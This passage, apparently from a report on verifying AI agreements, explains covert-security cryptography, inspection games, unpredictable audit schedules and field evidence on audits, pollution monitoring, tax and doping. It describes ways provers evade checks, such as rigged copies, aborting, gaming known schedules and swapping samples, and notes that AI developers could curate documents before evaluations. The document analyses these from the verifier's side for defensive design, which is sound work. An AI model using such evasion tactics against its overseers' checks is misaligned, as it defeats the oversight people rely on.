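The "strong explicit cheat" formulation adds that an exposed cheater learns nothing. In the 2010 version, Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker rule to letting bank robbers keep the money when they are caught. If the gain consists of other people's secrets, a caught cheater keeps it under the explicit formulation and forfeits it under the strong one. By the thresholds derived above, deterrence then requires ε ≥ G/L under the explicit formulation and ε ≥ G/(G + L) under the strong one. With ε = 1/2, the loss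 must be at least twice the gain under the explicit formulation, but only equal to it under the strong one.

The explicit and strong formulations differ even when detection is certain (ε = 1). Under the explicit formulation, the cheater may still learn the other parties' secrets. Under the strong formulation, it never learns them, and the protocol is as secure as one designed against malicious adversaries.

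### Opening one copy at random

Aumann and Lindell's protocol builds on a method by Andrew Yao in which one party scrambles a program so that the other can run it without seeing the first party's input. In Yao's original version, the first party can scramble a different program, perhaps one that reveals the second party's secrets. The two-copy inspection described earlier guards against this by exposing a rigged copy with probability 1/2, so ε = 1/2.

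With more copies, the second party opens all but one. A rigged copy does harm only if it is the one left closed, so ten copies give ε = 9/10. These are the least favorable conditions for random inspection, because a single violation is enough for the cheater's purpose and the inspector has to open 90 percent of the units to have a 90 percent chance of finding it. This is practical in cryptography because making another copy takes relatively little work and opening it destroys nothing of value.

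Choosing which copy to inspect at random isn't enough, because a cheater can also try to make the inspection meaningless. Aumann and Lindell describe a scrambled program with two sets of keys, one that makes it look correct and another that makes it compute something else. A cheater could supply the good keys for the copy the other party opens and the bad keys for the copy that party uses. To prevent this, the first party must send *commitments* to its keys along with the copies. A commitment cryptographically fixes a value without revealing it, so the first party can't switch keys after learning which copy the other has chosen.

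The cheater can also supply a faulty key that makes the computation fail only if one bit of the second party's secret input is 0. If the computation succeeds, the cheater learns that the bit is 1. The second party protects itself by splitting each bit into several random pieces that reveal the bit only when combined. The cheater would then have to guess all the pieces correctly, which is unlikely.

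This second line of attack affects the deterrence factor. With ℓ copies and m pieces per bit, the 2010 version gives

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1 − m))

Three copies and three pieces give an ε of exactly 1/2, and ten of each give about 9/10. With only two copies, ε can get very close to 1/2 if there are enough pieces, but each piece requires an extra cryptographic exchange.

The cheater could also refuse to continue when asked to open the rigged copy. If the others treated this as an innocent failure, the cheater would succeed half the time and never be caught. Aumann and Lindell therefore count stopping midway as cheating. Honest computers sometimes crash, but Aumann and Lindell point out that a party can save its progress to disk and resume. They also describe a less efficient variant in which the first party must supply its answer before it learns which copy the other party chose to inspect.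 The first party can still stop, but it has to decide without knowing whether the rigged copy was chosen.

### Why false accusations weaken deterrence

All three versions require a protocol to accuse only real cheaters. Aumann and Lindell call this *detection accuracy* and consider it crucial, because a cheater then cannot dismiss the accusation as a technical fault. The honest parties must also agree on who the cheater is, or they cannot punish anyone.

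False accusations weaken deterrence for another reason as well: they make honesty less attractive. Suppose an honest prover has a probability f of suffering the loss L by mistake. Deterrence then requires

(q − f)L ≥ (1 − q)G

For the warehouse owner with $1 million to gain and $9 million to lose, a 10 percent chance of detection was enough when honest owners were never punished. If 5 percent of honest owners lose their businesses anyway, the verifier needs a 14.5 percent chance of detection. As the false-alarm rate f approaches the detection probability q, the penalty stops deterring, because the prover is nearly as likely to suffer it without cheating. In his lecture, Becker also said that governments should consider the risk of punishing innocent people when choosing penalties.

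### Proof that convinces outsiders

Aumann and Lindell guarantee a chance of detection, which does not prevent the harm. Their theorem also does not include L. A protocol with ε = 1/2 may deter a bank that depends on its reputation but not an anonymous user who can come back the next day under another name.

In *Calling Out Cheaters*, Asharov and Orlandi try to increase what a cheater loses when caught. They note that in an ordinary covert protocol, the victim learns who cheated but can't convince anyone else, because someone who wanted to damage an innocent party's reputation could fabricate an identical record. A large company that cheats a private citizen may have little to fear, since the citizen has no evidence to take to court. According to *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), this drawback rules out covert protocols in many practical settings.

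Asharov and Orlandi's answer is *public verifiability*, which gives an honest party that detects cheating the unforgeable certificate described earlier, identifying the cheater to any outsider. This can considerably reduce the number of copies needed. As an illustration, suppose a company would gain 8 by cheating, lose 1 if only the victim could know, and lose 10 if it were publicly exposed. Without a public certificate, the threshold for deterrence is 8/9, or about 89 percent, which takes about ten copies in Aumann and Lindell's protocol. With one, the threshold falls to 8/18, or about 44 percent, and three copies are more than enough.

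Asharov and Orlandi explain why having both parties sign every message isn't enough to provide such evidence. A cheater that sees it is about to be exposed can stop before it signs the incriminating message. And to prove that the signed messages are incriminating, the victim might have to publish information that reveals its own secret input, which may be what the cheater was after.

Asharov and Orlandi's solution is a procedure called *signed oblivious transfer*. The first party prepares signed answers to every choice the second party could make. The second party receives the answer to the choice it made, and the first party doesn't learn which choice that was. By the time a cheater could know that it had been caught, the victim already has the signed evidence. Asharov and Orlandi also design the certificate so that publishing it reveals nothing about the victim's input. The resulting protocol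 is only slightly slower than Aumann and Lindell's, but it requires each party to register a public key in advance so that a signature can be traced to its owner.

Public proof of cheating deters only those who have a reputation to protect. *Financially Backed Covert Security*, by Faust, Hazay and colleagues, addresses settings such as the internet, where a disgraced participant can create a new identity. In their scheme, every party pays a deposit before the protocol begins. A judge, which can be a program running on a blockchain, returns the deposits of honest parties and destroys the deposit of anyone proven to have cheated. Because running programs on a blockchain costs money, the scheme arranges the evidence so that the judge has to recompute only one step of a disputed protocol.

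The deposit gives L a minimum value that everyone knows before they start. With ε = 1/2 and a cheater that learns nothing if caught, a deposit equal to the gain from cheating would be just enough to deter a risk-neutral party. The participants still have to estimate what cheating would be worth, and each must be willing to put that much money under the judge's control.

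## Why must the audits be unpredictable?

The detection formulas assume that the owner of the warehouse can't tell which boxes the inspector will open. If the inspector always opens the 20 boxes nearest the door, the owner will put the 200 boxes of contraband at the back, and the chance of finding any of them falls from 99 percent to zero. The dates of the visits must be unpredictable too. If the inspector always comes on the first Monday of the month, the owner will remove the contraband before each visit.

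Game theorists study this problem with *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone tempted to break a rule. Researchers have used these games to analyze arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution, according to von Stengel (2014). The simplest version has two players with two choices each, and it shows why the inspector has to randomize.

### A game with no stable choice

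Suppose the inspector either searches the whole warehouse or stays away. As before, the owner gains $1 million if the smuggling succeeds and loses $9 million if it is caught. A search costs the inspector $100,000 and always finds any contraband in time to prevent harm. Contraband that gets through does $2 million of harm, which the inspector counts as a loss.

| | Inspector searches | Inspector stays away |
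|---|---|---|
| Owner complies | Owner 0, inspector −$0.1 million | Owner 0, inspector 0 |
| Owner smuggles | Owner −$9 million, inspector −$0.1 million | Owner +$1 million, inspector −$2 million |

Whatever the owner and the inspector do, one of them will wish they had done something else. If the owner smuggles and the inspector stays away, the inspector should have searched. If the owner smuggles and the inspector searches, the owner should have complied. If the owner complies and the inspector searches, the search wastes $100,000, so the inspector should have stayed away. If the owner complies and the inspector stays away, the owner should have smuggled.

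It settles only if both sides randomize. The owner is indifferent between smuggling and complying when the chance of a search is 10 percent, which is the threshold G/(G + L) from the previous section. The inspector is indifferent when the cost of a search equals the harm it can be expected to prevent. If the owner smuggles with probability v, this means

v × $2 million = $0.1 million

so v is 5 percent. With a 10 percent chance of a search and a 5 percent chance of smuggling, neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, which is what game theorists mean by an equilibrium. Owners needn't roll dice for this to describe them. It is enough that about one warehouse in 20 contains contraband and that the inspector can't tell which.

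### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce cheating

If the owner's loss rises from $9 million to $19 million, the owner is indifferent when the chance of a search is only 5 percent, so the inspector searches half as often. The inspector's costs haven't changed, however, so the inspector is still indifferent only when the owner smuggles 5 percent of the time, and the heavier penalty doesn't reduce smuggling.

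In this game, each side's behavior depends on the other side's payoffs. If a search costs C and prevents harm H, the equilibrium rate of violation is C/H, regardless of the penalty. Making searches cheaper would therefore reduce smuggling more than raising the penalty would. If H is $2 million, cutting the cost of a search to $50,000 would lower the rate to 2.5 percent.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, drew attention to this result and named the mistake behind the usual intuition the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". The mistake is to treat the police like the weather. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella faces a fixed chance of rain, while a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who are also thinking about what drivers will do. Becker argued for severe penalties with little detection effort, but according to Spengler, that argument holds only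 if the probability of detection is set from outside the game.

Tsebelis's result assumes that the inspector can search less as soon as smuggling becomes rarer and does not benefit from the penalty. An inspector who kept the fines would have more reason to search when fines went up, and smuggling would fall. In the exchange *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (1990), William Bianco objected that the model should have the players meet repeatedly instead of once. This objection seems fair for treaties, where an inspector who inspects less carefully this year has to deal with the same government next year.

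### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

In equilibrium, the inspector loses $100,000 on average, partly through searches and partly through contraband that gets in. Suppose the inspector instead makes a binding promise to search with a probability of 11 percent. Smuggling would then lose the owner money on average, so the owner complies. The inspector spends $11,000 on average, and no contraband gets in.

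In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) use the term leadership for an inspector announcing a strategy and committing to it before the other side responds. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, apply the same principle to inspections that may raise false alarms, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions the inspected party will comply. The inspector announces only the probability of a search, because announcing the date would defeat the purpose.

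Committing to an inspection rate also makes heavier penalties useful again. With a loss of $19 million, a promised rate of 6 percent is enough to deter the owner, so the inspector can save almost half the cost without letting in any contraband. Becker's reasoning applies to an inspector who has committed to a rate, and Tsebelis's to one who decides each time whether to inspect.

A promise to keep searching is hard to honor. Once every owner complies, each search costs $100,000 and finds nothing, so an inspector who decided afresh each morning would not search. A finance ministry may also suggest stopping after ten years of clean reports. But if owners expect the searches to stop, they will start smuggling again. A treaty can reduce the temptation to stop by fixing a minimum search rate and setting the money aside in advance. It also helps if the inspected party can check that the inspector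 is keeping to the rate. The owner of one warehouse learns little from a year without a search, but the owners of 1,000 warehouses can easily count whether there were about 110 searches in total.

A fixed number of inspections is a poor substitute for a fixed rate. In a classic game by Melvin Dresher, the inspector has to spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. In the smallest case, the inspector has one inspection for two days, and the owner wants to smuggle once and would lose as much if caught as they would gain by succeeding. If the inspector searches on the first day, the owner can smuggle safely on the second. The inspector's best plan is to search on the first day with probability one third, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the second day goes uninspected. In the published version of von Stengel's *Recursive inspection games* (2016), an inspected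 party that faces a committed random schedule obeys the rule while inspections remain, but can break it without being caught once they run out.

An inspector who tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to search also makes one search every two days on average, but the owner now faces a 50% chance of discovery each day, which is just enough to remove any profit from smuggling. Treaties often set annual quotas instead, because governments want to know how much intrusion they are agreeing to. Such a quota should at least be large enough that it rarely runs out.

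### When predictable inspection does better

Several economists have worked out when random inspection is not the best policy. One reason to concentrate inspections is that there may be too few to deter violations everywhere. Suppose drivers use ten similar roads and will slow down on any road where the chance of a ticket is at least 20 percent, but the police have only enough patrols for an average chance of 10 percent across all ten. If they spread their patrols evenly, nobody slows down. If they announce that they will patrol only five of the roads, the chance there rises to 20 percent and half the roads become safer. With twice as many patrols, the police could deter speeding on every road and should keep the patrol locations secret.

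*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses speeding as a metaphor for school examinations. Students who find learning very hard may give up if the test could cover anything, so it is better to tell them exactly what it will cover. In a related model, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) finds that police who want to minimize crime may do best with occasional periods of intense surveillance at random times.

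Concentration helps in the example because drivers stay on their usual roads and making five roads safer is worth half as much as making all ten safer. Neither assumption holds for a covert adversary under an arms agreement. A government that wants to run a forbidden project will move it to the half that nobody is watching, and the other side gains very little from knowing that the watched half has no violations.

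Regular inspections can also make sense when the regulator wants information as well as good behavior. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality changes over time and depends partly on effort that nobody else can see. An inspection reveals the firm's current quality to the public, and the firm works hard because its profits depend on its reputation. If the regulator cares mainly about effort, inspections should come at random, with the same chance at every moment. With fixed dates, the firm would have little reason to make an effort just after an inspection and strong reasons to make one just before the next. If the regulator mainly wants to know the firm's quality, fixed dates are better, because random inspections can fall close together, and the second would reveal little when quality is unlikely to have changed much since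 the first.

When both aims matter, Varas and colleagues recommend a mixture. A firm that has just been inspected gets a "holiday" of fixed length. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool from which it draws at random. Firms still have a reason to work during the holiday because low quality tends to persist, so a firm that slacks may still have low quality when inspections resume. But a prover that can break a rule and leave no trace a day later could safely cheat during a guaranteed holiday.

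Whether audits must be unpredictable depends mainly on how long the evidence lasts. Imagine that an owner earns $1 million for each year of smuggling, keeps the money, and loses $9 million at the next inspection, which always reveals any smuggling since the last one. An inspection every nine years on a known date is just enough to deter the owner, because nine years of profit equal the penalty. Random inspections that come once in nine years on average are also just enough, because a one-in-nine chance of losing $9 million each year cancels that year's profit. But if the owner can destroy the evidence with a week's warning, only the random inspections still deter smuggling.

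Even when evidence lasts, either random or fixed inspection dates can be better if misconduct affects how long the relationship lasts. A bank that takes reckless risks may collapse before a distant fixed inspection date, so that date does little to deter it and random visits work better. A contractor who is paid by the month and drags out the job will still be there on the fixed date, whereas an honest one may have finished, saving the client the cost of an inspection, so fixed dates are cheaper.

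### Pollution on unwatched days

Published monitoring schedules let economists study what happens when everyone knows the date. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied air monitoring in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure fine particles only once every six days to save money. Running a site on this schedule costs roughly $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA publishes the calendar a year ahead. Counties that exceed the limits face costly restrictions on local factories and may lose federal highway money, so they have good reason to want low readings.

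Zou used satellite measurements, which cover every day, to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites in 563 counties between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. It was roughly level for the five unmonitored days and dipped on the sixth, when it was monitored.

The monitoring schedule is the obvious explanation for the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days, since it is hard to think of anything else that would follow a six-day cycle. Zou's other comparisons support this explanation. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. When 490 six-day sites closed, the gap of about 2 percent in their areas disappeared, because pollution rose on what had been the monitored days.

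The response was more calculated than the average shows. The gap was over 7 percent after a month in which pollution had exceeded the annual standard, and there was none when pollution was far below it. Local governments seem to have played a part. On days when the monitors were running, they were 10 percent more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou estimates that the schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings.

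Sites that measured every third day showed a gap of less than 0.3 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. More frequent monitoring may therefore be a partial substitute for secrecy, although Zou found gaming at some of these sites when there was no daily monitor nearby. The study shows that some polluters exploit a known schedule, but because it did not compare the published calendar with a random one, it doesn't show how much of this a secret schedule would have prevented.

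An unannounced inspection is still largely predictable if it always comes about a year after the last one. Inspections of American nursing homes are usually unannounced, but Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, find that their timing often follows a pattern that the homes can anticipate. The homes make less effort after an inspection, when another is unlikely, and more as the next one approaches. Patients' survival rises and falls with that effort.

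### Checkpoints that move

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a direct test. It reports an experiment with the state police in Rajasthan, India, during a campaign against drunk driving. A pilot covered 40 police stations in 2010, and a larger program covered 183 in 2011. The police chief first ranked the three best places in each area for catching drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned stations to hold evening checkpoints always at the best place, to rotate them among all three on random days, or to hold none. Stations that held checkpoints did so one to three times a week.

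Rotating checkpoints worked, while fixed ones had no significant effect. The abstract reports that rotation reduced accidents at night by 17 percent and deaths at night by 25 percent. The introduction gives the same figures for all stations with checkpoints combined, and attributes the effect mainly to those that rotated. CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a summary for police departments, puts the fall at rotating stations at 29 to 30 percent. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the accounts agree that rotation worked better.

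At fixed checkpoints, the police caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the campaign went on, apparently because drivers learned where the checkpoints were and took another road. Where the checkpoints rotated, the number caught per night stayed steady, and accidents stayed lower for 90 days after the campaign ended.

However, rotation both made the checkpoints harder to predict and brought police to three roads instead of one. Some drivers may have stayed sober because they had seen police on every route, and a published timetable covering all three roads might have achieved part of the effect. There was also almost no enforcement beforehand. Surveyors who visited stations without the program on 925 nights saw a checkpoint on only seven of them, so drivers had a lot to learn. Rotation may also have moved some of the problem to the daytime, since the CEBCP summary mentions signs that accidents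 during the day increased.

Banerjee and colleagues used their experimental results to simulate which police strategy would work best under different conditions. Given what drivers believed at the start, the best campaign would last about 100 days, long enough to convince them that the police were checking every road. If drivers had correctly understood the police strategy from the start, a 20-day campaign with 90 percent of checkpoints on the most popular road would have been better. The simulation agrees with the theoretical case for concentration. Whether to concentrate or spread out depends on what the other side knows and where else it can go. Because the prover in an AI agreement would be a government with intelligence services, it would presumably learn faster than the drivers in Rajasthan.

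### Commit first, draw later

The most important step in making an audit unpredictable is to draw the sample only after the prover has handed over a complete list of its units or a cryptographic commitment to its records. Suppose a prover keeps 10,000 records and the verifier will check 100. If the prover learns the sample before it submits the records, it needs to falsify only the violations among those 100. If it has to submit the records first, it must falsify every violation well enough to pass a check, because it doesn't know which records will be checked.

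Having the prover commit to its records first also makes it less important to keep the audit dates secret. The prover can't change those records before the auditor arrives, so both sides may know that the audit takes place every Friday. But the prover must not learn which records the auditor will ask for before it commits. Auditors still need surprise visits to check things that nobody can commit to, such as what is in a room.

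Committing first does not help with records that the prover never made. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined more than 1,300 American air monitors for signs that local governments switched them off when they expected high pollution, and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of suspicious monitors. A verifier should therefore treat a missing record as seriously as a bad one, and should have an independent way to know how many records should exist.

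The draw must be fair to both sides. If the prover can influence it, even slightly, the earlier calculations no longer hold. In the example with 300 violations and a sampling rate of 1 percent, a prover that could secretly repeat the draw 100 times and keep the result it preferred would raise its chance of escaping from 5 percent to over 99 percent. A verifier that wants the prover's secrets, as in Cankaya's scenario, could also cheat by picking the most revealing records and claiming they were drawn at random.

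Cryptographers have a simple way to stop either side from controlling which record is audited. To choose one of 1,000 records, each side secretly picks a number from 0 to 999 and sends the other a commitment to it. After both commitments arrive, they reveal the numbers, add them, and keep the last three digits. As long as one side picks its number at random, every record is equally likely to be chosen. The side that reveals second could still refuse to continue if it dislikes the result, so the rules have to count a refusal as cheating, as in Aumann and Lindell's protocol.

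For physical inspections, the notice must also be shorter than the time needed to clean up. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how outside evaluators might review AI developers, warns that a predictable schedule gives developers time to curate documents or influence how staff behave. It lists unannounced random spot checks as one option and notes that surprise visits are standard in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene.

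The IAEA's model agreement normally requires advance notice of routine inspections, but it allows the agency to make some of them unannounced, on the principle of random sampling. The agency's *short-notice random inspections* at plants that make fuel from low-enriched uranium combine surprise with a requirement that the operator commit to its declarations first. The operator declares the contents of each item to an electronic "mailbox", can't alter the declaration afterwards, and must keep the item at the plant for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive at short notice on unpredictable dates and check a sample of the items against the declarations. When the operator makes a declaration, it doesn't know whether inspectors will come before that item leaves.

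The agreed time that each item must stay on site matters a good deal. If inspectors came on 12 random days a year and each item stayed for two days, an item would have about a 6 percent chance of being there during a visit. If it stayed for ten days, the chance would be about 28 percent. With the longer stay, the operator has to store more material, but the inspectors don't have to visit more often. They do need to be able to get there quickly. An inspector who must apply for a visa before each visit gives the operator notice, whatever the agreement says.

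## Do random audits reduce cheating in practice?

The calculations so far describe a cheater who knows the chance of being caught and weighs it against the gain. Real cheaters may misjudge the chance, or find that being caught has little consequence for them. Field experiments can show how they respond, but researchers first have to measure something that people are trying to hide. Counting the violations that auditors report isn't enough, because more audits can uncover more violations even while people are committing fewer.

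### Roads in Java

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, got around this problem by digging holes in roads. He studied 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically around $8,800. Normally, a village had a 4 percent chance that the government's audit agency would check its project. In 283 villages, chosen at random by area, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

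When the roads were finished, Olken's engineers took ten core samples from each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared what each road should have cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Because some material is always lost during construction, he also built four short test roads to measure the normal loss.

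About 28 percent of the money was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, and 19 percent in villages where an audit was certain. The difference of 8.5 percentage points has a standard error of 4.4, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 17 points. Including smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls raised Olken's estimate to 9.1 points. In one analysis that compared villages only with others in the same district group, the estimate for roads alone fell to 4.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. The audits probably reduced theft by a worthwhile amount, but how much is uncertain.

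The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce cheating. Some villages had audits both during and after construction, while others were still waiting for their first audit when the engineers measured the road. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups.

However, this evidence is about audits that were certain to happen, not sparse ones, and even with those audits about a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. Olken attributes this to how rarely an audit led to a serious penalty. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were breaches of procedure, like missing receipts or a badly run tender. These findings were informative, since villages with better administrative scores had less money missing. But a missing receipt does not prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted.

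Officials had more to fear from their neighbors, because the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. Olken estimates that only about 6 percent of the money was missing in audited villages where the head faced re-election within two years. In the deterrence formulas, q therefore has to be the chance of a finding that leads to a penalty. That chance was far below 100 percent for these officials, although they could all expect an audit.

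### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's audits are closer to the random inspections in the warehouse example. In 2003, the federal government began choosing municipalities for audit in public draws held alongside the national lottery. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one or two weeks in each chosen municipality and checks a random selection of federally funded projects. A municipality's average chance of being chosen in any one draw was 1.3 percent, but its chance over a mayor's term ranged from 8.6 to 26.4 percent, depending on the state.

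Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, analyzed 983 audits from 2006 to 2013. They compared municipalities that the lottery had picked for the first time with those it had also picked before. Auditors found about 8 percent fewer acts of corruption in the municipalities picked before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 13 percent. The researchers found no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed forms. The published version (2018) also gives 8 percent.

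This figure shows what happens after officials have been through an audit. It does not show what happens when a government audits more often, because both groups faced the same chance of an audit. Avis and colleagues argue that mayors were unsure of the risk, because the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year with the federal budget, and that they learned about it from experience.

Mayors also learned from audits of neighboring municipalities. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbor lowered corruption by about 7.5 percent. Where there were no local media, neighbors' audits had no detectable effect. This fits the earlier point that deterrence depends on how likely the prover thinks detection is. But publicity can reassure a cheater who had overestimated the risk. When Avis and colleagues used a statistical model to simulate giving every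 municipality a radio station, corruption fell by only 1 to 2 percent, partly because some mayors would learn that audits were rarer than they had thought.

Past audits also increased the chance of later legal action against corruption by 20 percent. According to the model, fear of legal and similar consequences accounts for 72 percent of the reduction in corruption, and fear of losing an election accounts for most of the rest. These shares depend on the model's assumptions about how mayors learn, but they are consistent with Olken's finding that audits work better when consequences follow.

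The closest test of a higher chance of random audit is an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, which Avis and colleagues describe. In May 2009, the audit agency told 120 Brazilian municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, to one in four. The share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent. Most of the problem remained, and some of it was probably incompetence, which is harder to deter.

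The effect may also fade. Avis and colleagues cite research by Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe on Puerto Rico, where audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption at first, but the improvement disappeared by later rounds of audits. Puerto Rican mayors, unlike Brazilian ones, could anticipate when the auditors would come.

### Danish taxpayers

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

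The audits showed that Danes rarely evaded tax on income that was hard to hide, but many of those who could easily hide income did so. The working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts evasion at 0.3 percent for income that third parties such as employers and banks report to the tax office, and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reports. Since third parties report about 95 percent of all income, these rates imply that people evaded tax on about 2 percent of income overall.

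People who had been audited reported substantially more of their income the following year. Letters threatening an audit had a similar effect, and Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) found that it was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. This is good evidence for deterrence, because the letters were assigned at random and differed only in the stated chance of an audit.

Third-party reporting probably helps the Danish tax office more than random audits could. It gives the office a second record of nearly every payment, so a false declaration of wages stands out without an audit. The office can therefore check almost all wage declarations with little effort and save its auditors for the rest. A verifier that can obtain an independent record of what the prover did should do so before deciding how many random checks to make.

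### Does cheating move to what auditors miss?

Olken's auditors examined the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. In villages that were certain to be audited, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. Both estimates are imprecise, but the effects are large given that only 30 percent of households had such work.

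Olken considers the extra work given to relatives suggestive but not definitive evidence that one form of corruption replaced another. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Officials who expected an audit may have simply wanted workers they could trust, but then other people with many social ties should also have got more work, and Olken found no sign that they did. Even if he is right, the village may still have been better off, since relatives on the payroll at least help to build the road.

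A second experiment in the same villages was another example of narrow monitoring. Olken distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials did not fall, and materials made up a much larger part of the budget. This was probably because the workers who came were defending their own pay, while nobody had as strong a personal interest in the materials.

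Avis and colleagues looked for displacement in Brazil and didn't find it. Embezzlement, rigged purchasing and inflated invoices made up similar shares of the corruption in municipalities with and without a previous audit. Unlike Olken, they had no measure of corruption apart from what the auditors found, so they also considered whether mayors had just learned to hide it better. If mayors had learned what auditors look for, auditors should find less when they return to the same sectors. There was no sign of this, but the test covers only 217 audits, and its margin of error includes a fall of about a third.

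### Why extra random inspections did little in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), had much less encouraging results. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which increased inspections at a random half of nearly 1,000 industrial plants. Those plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but compliance improved only marginally and average emissions did not fall significantly.

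The explanation is that the regulator largely reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the legal limit. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they used what they already knew to look for such polluters. The extra random visits mostly found ordinary violations, for which the regulator did little more than send a letter. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the average extra inspection cost plants about half as much as a normal one.

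Suppose, for example, that 5 percent of plants are extreme polluters, and that inspectors who use their own judgment to choose plants find one on 15 percent of their visits. If only extreme polluters pay a penalty, a random visit is a third as likely to lead to a penalty as a visit the inspectors choose, so doubling the number of visits by adding random ones raises the number of penalties by only a third.

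This is a good argument for letting inspectors follow up suspicions, but a weaker one for abandoning random checks. Targeting works well when violators are easy to recognize, and a factory with a filthy chimney may be. A covert adversary tries to look like everyone else, and if inspectors only visit sites they suspect, it can cheat at the others. A sensible verifier would divide its inspections between targeted and random ones. The Gujarat experiment also shows that counting inspections and citations is a poor way to judge whether a scheme deters violations.

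### Many tests, few positives

Elite athletes are closer to covert adversaries than village officials are, because they face frequent drug tests, many unannounced, and a positive result can end a career. In most years, only 1 or 2 percent of samples worldwide test positive for a banned substance. Either very few athletes dope, or the tests miss most of those who do.

Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018), in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, surveyed 2,167 athletes at two competitions in 2011 to estimate how common doping was. The survey used chance to decide whether each athlete answered a question about doping or a harmless question about a birthday, so that nobody who saw a "yes" could tell which question it answered. The researchers knew the odds of an athlete getting each question, so they could still work out the overall rate of doping.

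| Competition | Estimated share who had doped in the past year (95% confidence interval) | Share who tested positive at the event |
|---|---|---|
| World Championships in Athletics | 43.6% (39.4–47.9%) | 0.5% |
| Pan-Arab Games | 57.1% (52.4–61.8%) | 3.6% |

If these estimates are right, a test at the World Championships caught only about one in 90 of the athletes who had doped that year. But the estimates could easily be too high. Athletes who ticked a box without reading the question would push the result towards 50 percent, and both estimates are close to that. Even if only 10 percent of the athletes at the World Championships had doped that year, the test caught one in 20 of them.

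Much of the gap between the two columns arises because the survey asked about a whole year, while a test detects only what is in the body on the day. Some drugs become undetectable within days, and small doses of some can do so within hours. An athlete who knows the date of a competition can stop taking them early enough to test negative, much as polluters pollute less on monitored days.

Surprise tests help, but they can catch a drug only while it is detectable. Suppose an athlete takes a drug 12 times in a year, each dose is detectable for two days, and six perfectly reliable tests come on random days. The chance of at least one positive is about a third. If smaller doses cut the window to half a day, the chance falls below 10 percent. Sports authorities have responded to this limit by tracking athletes' blood values over months and years, since doping can disturb these for longer than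 the drug remains detectable.

This evidence shows that cheating can be widespread despite a severe penalty and many random tests. It doesn't prove that testing fails to deter, because without tests doping might be even more common and athletes might take larger and more dangerous doses.

Doping also offers a rare example of a state evading random checks. Richard McLaren's 2016 investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency found that Russian officials had protected doped athletes for years. The Moscow laboratory reported positive samples as negative, and at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, officials, with the security service's help, secretly swapped athletes' urine for clean samples. More random tests would have achieved little, because the state controlled what happened to the samples afterwards. The laboratory's former director revealed much of the scheme after leaving the country.

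### How far does this carry over to states?

Apart from the Russian case, these studies concern people and firms that a government could punish, and no such authority stands above a state. Village officials in Java seldom faced prosecution even after an audit found problems, so it would be unwise to assume that a powerful government will face consequences when an inspector finds a violation.

The scale of the cheating also differs, which may work in the verifier's favor. An official who steals 19 percent of a road budget instead of 28 still makes money. Random checks deter projects that need many violations better than they deter petty cheating, so the money still missing in Java is weak evidence against using them to prevent a project that needs thousands. Nor is it evidence for using them, because no cheater in these experiments had an all-or-nothing aim.

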